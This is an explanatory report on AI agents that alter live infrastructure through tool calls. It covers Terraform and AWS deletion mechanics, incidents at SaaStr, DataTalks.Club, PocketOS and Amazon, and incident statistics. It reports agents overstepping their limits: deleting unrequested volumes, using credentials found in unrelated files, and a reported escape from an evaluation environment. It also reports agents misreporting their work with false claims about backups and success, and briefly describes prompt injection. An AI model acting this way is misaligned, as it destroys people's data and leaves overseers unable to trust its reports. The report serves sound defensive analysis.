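# AI agents that change infrastructure through tool calls, and the case for checks at the tool boundary

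## How a tool call changes a live system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their loop, in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Many agents do software work, using tools that include a shell, for running typed commands on a computer, and the interfaces of cloud providers, which rent out servers, databases and storage. An agent with these tools can do much of what a system administrator does from a keyboard, including deleting things, and companies have already lost live databases this way.

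How much harm a deletion does depends first on which system it affects. Companies that run software commonly keep more than one copy of a system. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy used for testing. Engineers build staging to resemble production so that test results are more likely to apply to the live system. The two therefore tend to share names, layouts and settings, which can make them hard to tell apart in a list.

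For example, a company might rent two storage volumes, or disks, from a cloud provider. The first, vol-41, belongs to staging and holds an old test database. The second, vol-42, belongs to production and holds customers' orders. Someone asks an agent to remove the old test database. The agent has a tool called `delete_volume(id)`, whose only input is a volume's identifier. The correct call, `delete_volume("vol-41")`, differs by one digit from the call that would delete the orders.

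### From the model's output to the deleted disk

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, the tool call, which contains a tool's name and a set of arguments, and software outside the model carries it out. When the model produces the call, its input holds the user's message, a description of each tool and the results of earlier calls, perhaps including a list of volumes, but not the tool's code. If `delete_volume` also wipes a volume's backups, the model knows this only if the tool's author put it in the description or an earlier result revealed it. The model can still avoid the harm at this stage by asking the user which volume they mean.

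The harness, the program around the model, then reads the call, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, which either makes another call or finishes. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. One reply may contain several calls, and in the basic loop the harness runs every one.

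The tool boundary is the point where a proposed call has left the model but has not yet taken effect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call it the execution boundary, between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", and regard it as the only place where enforcement is possible. That is true only if the boundary includes the cloud provider, which can refuse the same call later. The harness is still well placed to intervene because it has the exact call and the conversation that led to it, and it can run the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. A tool-call check is a mechanism outside the acting model that makes this decision.

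Whether a person approves a tool call before it runs depends on the product and its settings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from confirmation of every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to fully autonomous execution. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require this or prescribe a particular form of interaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported that from 14 August most plans would start new sessions in auto mode, where a classifier model takes over the approvals, as Anthropic described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some tools bypass the user's own harness. Anthropic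 runs web searches and certain code execution on its own servers, and the user's application normally receives the result after the tool has run.

The tool then runs ordinary code that turns `delete_volume("vol-42")` into a request that the cloud provider accepts. Unless its developer passed along more context, the tool receives only the volume's identifier, not the sentence about an old test database. The developer could have made the tool look up the volume's environment and refuse to delete production volumes. Such checks are harder to build into a shell tool because its single argument can be any command.

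The request also needs a credential, which is a key, token or login that lets its holder act on a system. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how Amazon's cloud service decides whether to allow a request. AWS matches the credential to a principal, the user or role under whose authority the request runs. It then gathers the operation, the resource, the principal and its permissions, the time and network address, and data about the resource such as its tags. AWS refuses requests that aren't explicitly permitted, except that those made with the account's root credentials generally go through. An explicit prohibition overrides any permission. AWS doesn't check what the user wanted done, so if the agent's key may delete any volume, AWS will authorise both calls. It could refuse the one for vol-42 if, before the call arrived, an administrator had tagged that volume as production and written a rule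 about the tag.

AWS's real counterpart of the example tool, *DeleteVolume*, is almost as simple. It requires only the volume's ID, an opaque string such as vol-1234567890abcdef0, and has no field that distinguishes staging from production. An optional setting named DryRun checks whether the caller has permission without deleting anything, but it would return the same result for both volumes if the key covers both. AWS deletes a volume only if it isn't attached to a server, so the call would fail on a production disk in active use. It would still delete a detached production disk, and an agent that may also detach volumes could detach the disk first.

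After AWS accepts the request, the volume can remain in a "deleting" state for several minutes. The response contains a request ID and the value `true`, in the same form whichever volume the request named. The harness passes the response back to the model, and the loop continues. The model may well finish by reporting that the old test database has been removed. To recover the data, the company then needs a backup outside the blast radius, which is everything the mistaken operation could damage.

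### Operations that reach many objects at once

A tool call can do harm on this scale without deleting anything. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides a cloud service in two. The data plane does the daily work, such as reading from and writing to a disk. The control plane creates, changes, lists and deletes resources. AWS counts even the launch of a single server as a control plane operation, but the parts that matter most for damage are the shared ones, which configure routing, quotas or deployment for many resources together. For example, a wrong route can stop every customer from reaching the databases, even though the databases are intact.

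Engineers also bundle operations on purpose. Instead of calling the provider once per disk, they describe a whole arrangement of servers, networks and databases in text files and leave a program to make the calls. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, works this way. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains its three basic commands:

- `terraform plan` compares the files with the real infrastructure and lists the changes that would bring the two into line. It changes nothing.
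- `terraform apply` makes the same comparison and then carries out the changes through the provider's API, the interface through which programs send it requests.
- `terraform destroy` removes every resource that the current working directory and workspace manage.

Terraform's `apply` and `destroy` ask for confirmation before making changes, unless the command includes a flag that skips it. When an agent runs the command, the prompt appears in the agent's own terminal, so it is a safeguard only if the harness brings a person in. A person can also review the changes earlier, because `plan` can save them to a file. When given that file, `apply` makes only those changes, even if the configuration has changed since.

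Terraform keeps a record called the state file, which connects the configuration files with real objects. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server that the configuration names "foo" and the provider lists as i-abcd1234; the state file stores that pairing. By default it is a local file called terraform.tfstate, although HashiCorp's *State* recommends shared remote storage. If an engineer copies a project to a new laptop without the state file, Terraform has no record that anything exists. A worked example from HashiCorp shows that, with an empty state, Terraform plans to create every resource the files declare. The opposite error, in which the state lists an object that the configuration omits, is worse because Terraform plans to destroy that object. A routine `apply` can therefore delete many resources if an old state file is used with a new, shorter configuration.

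This makes a Terraform command harder to judge from outside than a call to `delete_volume`. The call `delete_volume("vol-42")` names its target, the object that the operation changes. `terraform destroy` doesn't name a database, so a reader has to open the state file to find out what it will delete. The operation's scope, meaning how much it changes compared with what the task needs, depends on which resources someone chose to group together. If the company had put vol-41 and vol-42 in one Terraform project, a `destroy` intended for the old test database would also delete the customers' orders.

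### Which calls belong to the threat class

This report covers tool calls in which the model chooses the operation at run time, the agent has the permissions to carry it out, and the operation affects a system that other people depend on.

The first condition excludes fixed scripts. A nightly job that always deletes vol-42 is badly designed, but its author chose the operation and a colleague could have read it beforehand. Nobody can read an agent's call until the model produces it. The second condition excludes a chatbot that suggests a command for a person to paste, because that person supplies the authority and can notice a mistake. It also excludes an agent whose key AWS will refuse. The third excludes an agent that damages only its own scratch folder. Ji and colleagues draw a similar contrast in their benchmark, which places the same operation either on a contained surface or on a shared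 or production one, where a mistake spreads to others and nobody can undo it.

Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode lists four reasons why calls in this class go wrong, three of which cover most cases.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a wrong belief about the target. For example, it might mean to delete the test database but delete the orders instead, because it thinks vol-42, the volume that holds them, is the test database. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

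In the second kind, the agent has the facts right but takes an extra action on its own initiative. For example, it deletes vol-41 as asked, notices that vol-42 looks idle, and deletes that too. Or the provider rejects its key and it looks for another, as an agent at Anthropic did when it searched configuration files for spare tokens after a login error. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such behaviour as a failure of authorisation, separate from failures of ability, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage with a step that nobody authorised.

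In prompt injection, the third origin, an attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, the attacker might add a note to the company's ticket system saying that vol-42 is the obsolete volume and must be deleted today.

Anthropic's fourth reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, and in March the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. That claim is harder to make without qualification after the July 2026 incident that Lee and Lee describe, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident might equally count as an extreme case of an agent acting on its own initiative.

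The first two origins are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's log includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. That sounds like a mistake, but Anthropic classifies it as overeagerness. Roughly, the call was a mistake if the agent lacked a fact ("vol-42 is production"), and the agent overstepped if it lacked permission. The distinction matters for prevention, because a better inventory of volumes can prevent mistakes but does little to stop an agent from overstepping. It matters less at the tool boundary, because all three origins can produce the same call, `delete_volume("vol-42")`, and Anthropic's answer to each is to block the action.

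### Cases at the edge

If an agent writes faulty code and a person reviews it, deploys it a week later and takes the site down, the agent has not changed infrastructure through a tool call. The agent wrote the code, but the person decided to deploy it and did so on their own authority. Existing practice mostly follows this distinction. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a classifier because people can review them in version control, and Ji and colleagues sort their tasks by the object the user wanted changed, not by later consequences. But where a company has set up automatic deployment, a push to the main branch that goes live with no person in between is itself a change to production. Similarly, an agent using Terraform changes infrastructure when it runs `apply`, not when it edits the configuration.

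A read-only query is the harder case. An agent asked for a sales figure might run a query so heavy that the production database stops answering customers. It alters no data, yet it meets all three conditions, and for the customers the outage is as real as any other. So it belongs in the class, even though some definitions miss it. Qu and colleagues count an operation as overeager when

op ∉ A and (the operation writes something, or it reads from R),

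where A is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, openly or by implication, and R is a list of sensitive locations drawn up in advance, such as stored login keys. A query for a sales figure lies inside A and writes nothing, so it fails the test twice over. That is reasonable for a study of authorisation, but a check that waves through everything labelled "read" would have the same gap. Reading uses up shared capacity. HashiCorp notes that cloud providers almost always limit the rate of API requests, and that large users of Terraform switch off its routine refresh of every resource partly for that reason.

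Last, the user may want the deletion. Someone writes: "Delete vol-42. It is the old production disk, and we moved the orders last month." The resulting call meets the three conditions and harms nobody. A call that meets the conditions can therefore do damage, but whether it does depends on facts that the call does not contain. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried a classifier that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. The classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the messages back supplies the user's intent but cannot correct the user's mistakes. If a user types vol-42 but means vol-41, an agent that follows the instruction exactly will still delete the orders.

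## Documented cases of agents damaging production systems

Public accounts of three data deletions by agents between July 2025 and April 2026, at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, are detailed enough to follow each incident from the task to the recovery. None mentions an attacker. The fullest account of each incident comes from the owner who lost the data. The owners knew what they had asked for and what they lost, but they had little insight into why the agent acted as it did, and two of the three were complaining about a vendor at the time. The vendors' replies confirm some of the owners' claims and contradict others.

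### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a service for building and hosting applications. Its agent writes software from plain-language descriptions, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run subscription software businesses. SaaStr later wrote that the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of this work.

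At the time, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. Instructions in a project file called replit.md also required the agent to get explicit permission before making changes and to show every proposed change first, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

Replit gave the agent direct access to the database during development, so the agent didn't have to find a credential. Replit also used a single database for preview, testing and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Any command the agent ran while working on the app could therefore reach the live records.

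The command was probably `npm run db:push`. In Lemkin's screenshots, which heise describes, the agent reports that the database appears empty and later states that it ran this command without permission. The second statement is heise's only source for the command. `npm run` starts a script that the project defines, so the database and the effect on its data don't appear in the command. As with `terraform destroy`, a reader has to look elsewhere to learn what it will change.

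The freeze consisted of the warnings and the project file, and nothing outside the model enforced it. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true code freeze impossible to enforce, so the agent could run commands against live data throughout.

SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, which it calls the entire production database. Lemkin was more measured in remarks reported by heise, saying that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

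The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed. Both claims were false, and he got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation and believes the error nearly prevented the recovery.

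Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", as quoted by NDTV. He offered Lemkin a refund, promised a postmortem and announced that Replit had begun giving applications separate development and production databases. Both sides therefore agree that the agent deleted the data and that a shared database made this possible, but the agent's reason for running the command is much less certain.

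### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev described the second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already had a Terraform setup there for DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Claude Code advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he added the new site to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

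On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and remove only those, and this task led to the deletion.

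While the agent was doing this, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and told the agent where to find it so that it could compare the new resources with the archived ones. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file, whose absence had caused the duplicates, listed the whole course platform, so restoring it exposed production. Grigorev didn't notice the replacement.

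The agent was already running Terraform and AWS commands with access that let it create and delete production resources, so here too it didn't need to search for a credential.

The agent said that it couldn't finish the cleanup with its current approach and would use `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. But the old state file was in place, so the command also covered the course platform. His timeline calls it an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that Terraform's own confirmation prompt didn't appear.

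Neither Grigorev nor the agent checked the list of objects that Terraform was about to destroy against the list of duplicates. Grigorev writes that he had treated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as work he could delegate, and that this removed the last safety layer. He saw the agent's proposal and had time to object, but the proposal was a sentence about tidiness that did not list what would be destroyed.

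The command removed the database, the private network around it, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the server used for administrative access. The automated snapshots disappeared too. AWS support told Grigorev that the request to delete the database had included deleting the snapshots.

He recovered the data through AWS, partly by luck. The console still listed an event for the previous night's backup, but he couldn't open the backup. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes of his new ticket. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

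This account comes from Grigorev alone, and no separate statement from AWS or Anthropic supports it. It is still good evidence, because he gives times, explains a technical cause that fits how Terraform works, and blames himself when it would have been easier to blame the agent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

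Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, and that it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes instead that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. Both accounts can be partly right, since the task concerned staging and the agent did in practice have access to production, though Crane maintains that he never knowingly granted it. The foundation also writes that the agent deleted production code, whereas Crane and Railway both describe a deleted database.

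The agent got its access from an API token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and project tokens can be limited to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Crane was wrong about environments, but his complaint about operations holds for these three types of token, none of which can be limited to managing domains. Only a separate login method for third-party apps offers permissions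 that detailed.

Both sides published the same call, a request to Railway's API containing `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. Like `delete_volume("vol-42")` in the earlier example, it identifies the volume but doesn't indicate that it is a production volume. Crane says the call took nine seconds.

Railway's API checked the token and deleted the volume at once. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet the API was working as documented. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window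 to the API.

The backups on the volume seemed to have been deleted with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Accounts differ on whether all the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane confirms that Railway recovered the data, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Cooper restored the data within an hour on the Sunday evening but that a three-month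 gap remains, and Techzine writes that PocketOS couldn't fully recover data from recent months.

Railway's account of a full recovery is more likely than The Deep Dive's report of a gap. That gap runs from PocketOS's last external backup to the deletion, the same period for which Crane was missing data before Railway stepped in. The report may have combined Crane's Saturday post with Sunday's news. Still, Crane didn't say in his short message whether the recovery was complete, and Railway had a strong incentive to describe it that way.

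According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the API call had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. These copies don't cover every kind of deletion. Another customer, who had erased tables with a command inside a database, asked for the same recovery. A reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two situations very different. At PocketOS, the agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway had a snapshot for that event.

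Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all thought their data might be permanently lost, but each recovered most or all of it. None of them had arranged the copy they recovered from with this kind of accident in mind. Grigorev and Crane relied on copies they couldn't see, and Lemkin used one that the agent had told him didn't exist.

Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive both reported seeing no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. According to Cursor documentation quoted by Crane, the product has guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments, but why they didn't stop the call remains unexplained.

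### Amazon's disputed Kiro outage

Kiro is Amazon's own coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked it to an AWS outage of the previous December, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder summarises that report, and Amazon answered it in a public statement. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
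| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role, which could have had the same result with any tool or a manual action |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| System affected | A customer-facing system; an internal postmortem dealt with cost management features | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions |
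| Other outages | A second recent incident, which multiple employees confirmed | The claim of a second event is "entirely false" |

The two explanations of the cause are compatible. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and AWS may have allowed it because the role had too many permissions. Amazon's statement covers the permissions but not who or what chose the deletion. A person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but it's unclear whether an engineer would have thought deletion was sensible. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would apply in either case.

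The disagreement continued in March. Fortune (2026), relaying reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, wrote that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. Kiro's role in the December outage is therefore plausible and supported by several insiders, but outsiders can't confirm it. The public record also lacks the exact call and the credential, so nobody can reconstruct this case as they can the other three.

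### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Two of these cases became famous partly because the agent appeared to confess. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database. The agent at PocketOS listed the principles it had violated, and Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

It is easy to give such statements too much weight. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates the answer from the text in its input, as it does any other reply, without consulting a separate record of its reasons. After a deletion, that text includes the command, the result, the project's rules and an angry question. An apology that cites the rules is a natural continuation of that text, whether or not the rules influenced the call. The word "panicked" describes how a person might have felt, but the screenshots don't show that a comparable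 state caused the command.

The Replit agent was also unreliable about simpler matters. According to Lemkin, it had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports before the deletion, and afterwards it was wrong about the backups. Lemkin told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. The agent's claims about its own motives need checking too, and they are much harder to check than its claims about backups.

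The one system rule quoted in the PocketOS text forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and `volumeDelete` is not a git command. The agent argued that it had broken the rule because deleting a volume is far worse than the git operations the rule names. That is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose, but the rule as quoted didn't cover the call. Crane's claim that the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had is therefore stronger than the text supports.

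Investigators can still check some of what an agent says in a confession. The PocketOS agent said it never verified whether the volume belonged to more than one environment, and the log of its tool calls would show whether it looked the volume up before deleting it. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which no log can confirm. The DataTalks.Club agent's remark that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner is somewhat better evidence than a confession, because the agent wrote it before the deletion, when nobody was asking for an explanation.

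Crane's most general conclusion holds despite these doubts, and would hold even if the confession were pure invention. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote, referring to the standing instructions that a product places in the model's input. These instructions can make a call less likely, but they don't stop the harness from running it once the model has produced it. One incident can't show how much less likely they make such calls, because people don't write posts about the times an agent read the rule and asked first.

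### Headlines and incident databases

In autumn 2026 several outlets reported that an AI agent had erased a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The story came from anonymous sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. The finished edit had certainly disappeared, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed the show to 2027. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season.

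Reports conflict on whether an AI agent caused the loss. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes it to an agent, but the article reports that TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the claim that an agent was responsible wasn't true. TV4's own news department had repeated the claim before she denied it. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not fully rule out AI.

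TV4 hasn't published its investigation, and "the human factor" could include a person who gave an agent too much access, as "user error" does in Amazon's statement. But the only evidence for an agent is what unnamed sources told one newspaper, and the broadcaster denies it. Despite the headlines, the case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent unless better evidence appears.

TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* also mentions that Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds after a developer set it to work on a personal project. The claim remains unverified, and the files belonged to a single user, not a production system.

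Companies have also disclosed incidents from their own tests, and in 2026 some agents being tested acted on outside systems, as Observator News reports.

Incident databases can repeat errors from the reports they collect, or add new ones. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that treats two outages as established, although Amazon denies the second. The summary also states that Kiro made "unauthorized" changes, but even the Financial Times' account, as The Decoder relays it, says engineers allowed Kiro to make them. For PocketOS, the AI Incident Database stores a Cyber Security News report, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", although that day was a Saturday. Crane's own post and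 Live Science both date the deletion to 24 April.

First-hand accounts contain mistakes as well. Crane quotes a reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper hasn't personally responded in public. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, while his customers were still without their data, and he described the backups as gone because they appeared so to him. A wrong date does little harm, but whether an account says "the agent chose to delete it" or "someone misconfigured a role" determines how the case is classified, and that affects any incident count based on these databases.

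## How agents pick the wrong target or do too much

An agent can damage a live system by changing the wrong object or by changing more than its task requires. Either error can delete a customer database, but a precaution against one may not prevent the other.

### Wrong target and excess scope

Ji and colleagues define both errors for their benchmark, UnderSpecBench. An agent hits the wrong target when it acts on an object other than the intended one, such as a protected object, one with a different owner, or the wrong item in a list. An action has excess scope, which they call OverScope, when it goes beyond the minimum the task requires, for example because the command is broader or more destructive than necessary. An action can have excess scope even if its target is correct.

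In the two-volume example, the user wants to remove the old test database on vol-41, and vol-42 holds the customers' orders. The agent could go wrong in several ways:

- `delete_volume("vol-42")` hits the wrong target. The agent deletes one volume, as it should, but picks the wrong one.
- A command that deletes every detached volume has excess scope. It removes vol-41, as the user wanted, along with any other volume that happens to be detached at the time.
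- `delete_volume("vol-41")` has excess scope if the disk also holds a second test database that a colleague still needs. The agent picked the right disk but should have deleted only one of the databases on it.

If the user writes "vol-41" in the request, the agent is less likely to delete vol-42. But it is just as likely to delete the colleague's database, because the user still hasn't specified whether to delete one database or the whole disk.

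Real incidents don't always fit one label. At DataTalks.Club, `terraform destroy` had excess scope, since Grigorev wanted to remove some duplicates but the command also covered the course platform. The PocketOS deletion had both excess scope and the wrong target. The task didn't call for deleting anything, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had expected to affect only staging.

An agent can do too much by creating resources as well as by deleting them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicates of other services. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill reached $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

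### Other recurring patterns

An agent may also use a credential it finds while working, as the PocketOS agent did. In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user asked an agent to debug a web service that kept returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine, took secrets from a file named .env.server and put them into its own request, which exposed them in an external service's logs. The user may have deliberately given the agent a key for staging only, but the cloud provider authorises each request by the key sent with it, so a found key with wider access can bypass that limit.

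Agents also spread credentials. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to move an old database to a new layout. All four opened a settings file and copied its production credentials into files or logs, although they could have referred to them by variable name. The credentials were fake, but in a real project the next person or agent to open those files would have found working ones.

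Agents also sometimes delete a resource and recreate it instead of repairing it. Engineers often do this with servers, because the configuration files contain everything needed to build an identical one. Doing it with a database is dangerous, because Terraform can recreate the database's name and settings but not its data. The Financial Times reported that Kiro made this kind of choice, but Amazon disputes the account.

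Sometimes an agent tries to repair something that isn't broken. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a login system had failed, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild features that already existed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents tests in which someone falsely accuses the agent of an error. In one task, a build system has correctly moved from version 14 to version 20 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, and the agent does damage if it goes back to version 14. In another, the agent can delete a valid reminder, and that needless correction can lead it to publish a false cancellation.

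Finally, an agent may report a success that didn't occur. One developer told an agent to add code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. According to the report that Al Hasan and Biswas reproduce, the agent then said that it had undone the change and that a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still in place. A false report like this delays the repair and may lead someone to build on a broken system.

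It can be hard to say whether such a report is false. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested agents on small code repositories with hidden tests that the agents couldn't read. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, worked through 36 steps with a file of project rules. In 11 of them, it reported the task complete with all tests passing but failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, but its claim to have completed the task was arguable because it had followed a project rule that conflicted with the task as Dhuri understood it.

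Outright false claims of success also seem uncommon on small coding jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on 14 agent configurations in six scenarios, each run three times. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The configurations differed much more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in all six replies, whereas Codex went along with the user every time. An agent that goes along with the user would be little help to someone who types vol-42 but means vol-41.

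### What the incident collections count

To find out which failures occur in ordinary use, Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from 13 GitHub repositories. Three language models voted on which reports might concern safety, which narrowed the set to 789. Three people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences, leaving 547 incidents.

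The most common labels were as follows. One incident can have several.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an authorisation limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or of earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| "Deception": claimed an action or investigation without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
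| "Fabrication": forged evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 9.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas use the words "deception" and "fabrication" for what agents wrote, without claiming that the models intended to deceive anyone.

They rated 176 incidents as high in severity and 150 as critical, together nearly 60% of the total. "Critical" means immediate, irreversible harm, and the examples given are the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and the $2,400 Azure bill. Both did harm, but neither is an outage, so the 326 incidents can't be read as a count of companies that lost production systems. People are also more likely to write a public report about lost work than about a badly named variable, so any collection of complaints will overrepresent severe incidents.

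*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a wider scope. It draws on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records. The search found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation that supports it. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and text-only tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules. An attack with thousands of victims counts as one record, and so does a single deleted database.

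Most of these records don't describe harm. In 199 of them a researcher or company disclosed a vulnerability, and another 86 are research demonstrations; only 5 of these 285 involved harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The remaining 92 are failures without an adversary, and 87 of them caused harm, but that group includes machines such as self-driving vehicles. Among systems built on generative AI in which the agent itself acted, 38 records are failures without an adversary, of which 34 caused harm, while attacks in the wild caused harm in 44. Ordinary error therefore accounts for a large part of the harm in the registry, though not the majority. The totals cover browser assistants and office software as well as infrastructure, so they don't establish how much of the harm in production systems comes from error and how much from attacks.

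Neither collection can tell a company how likely the next tool call is to do harm. That rate would be

harm per call = harmful calls ÷ all calls.

The researchers can't calculate how often agents' tool calls are destructive because they don't know the total number of calls. The 134 destructive operations on GitHub could have come from a hundred thousand calls or from ten billion. That count is also incomplete, because many companies don't publish their accidents and many users don't report theirs.

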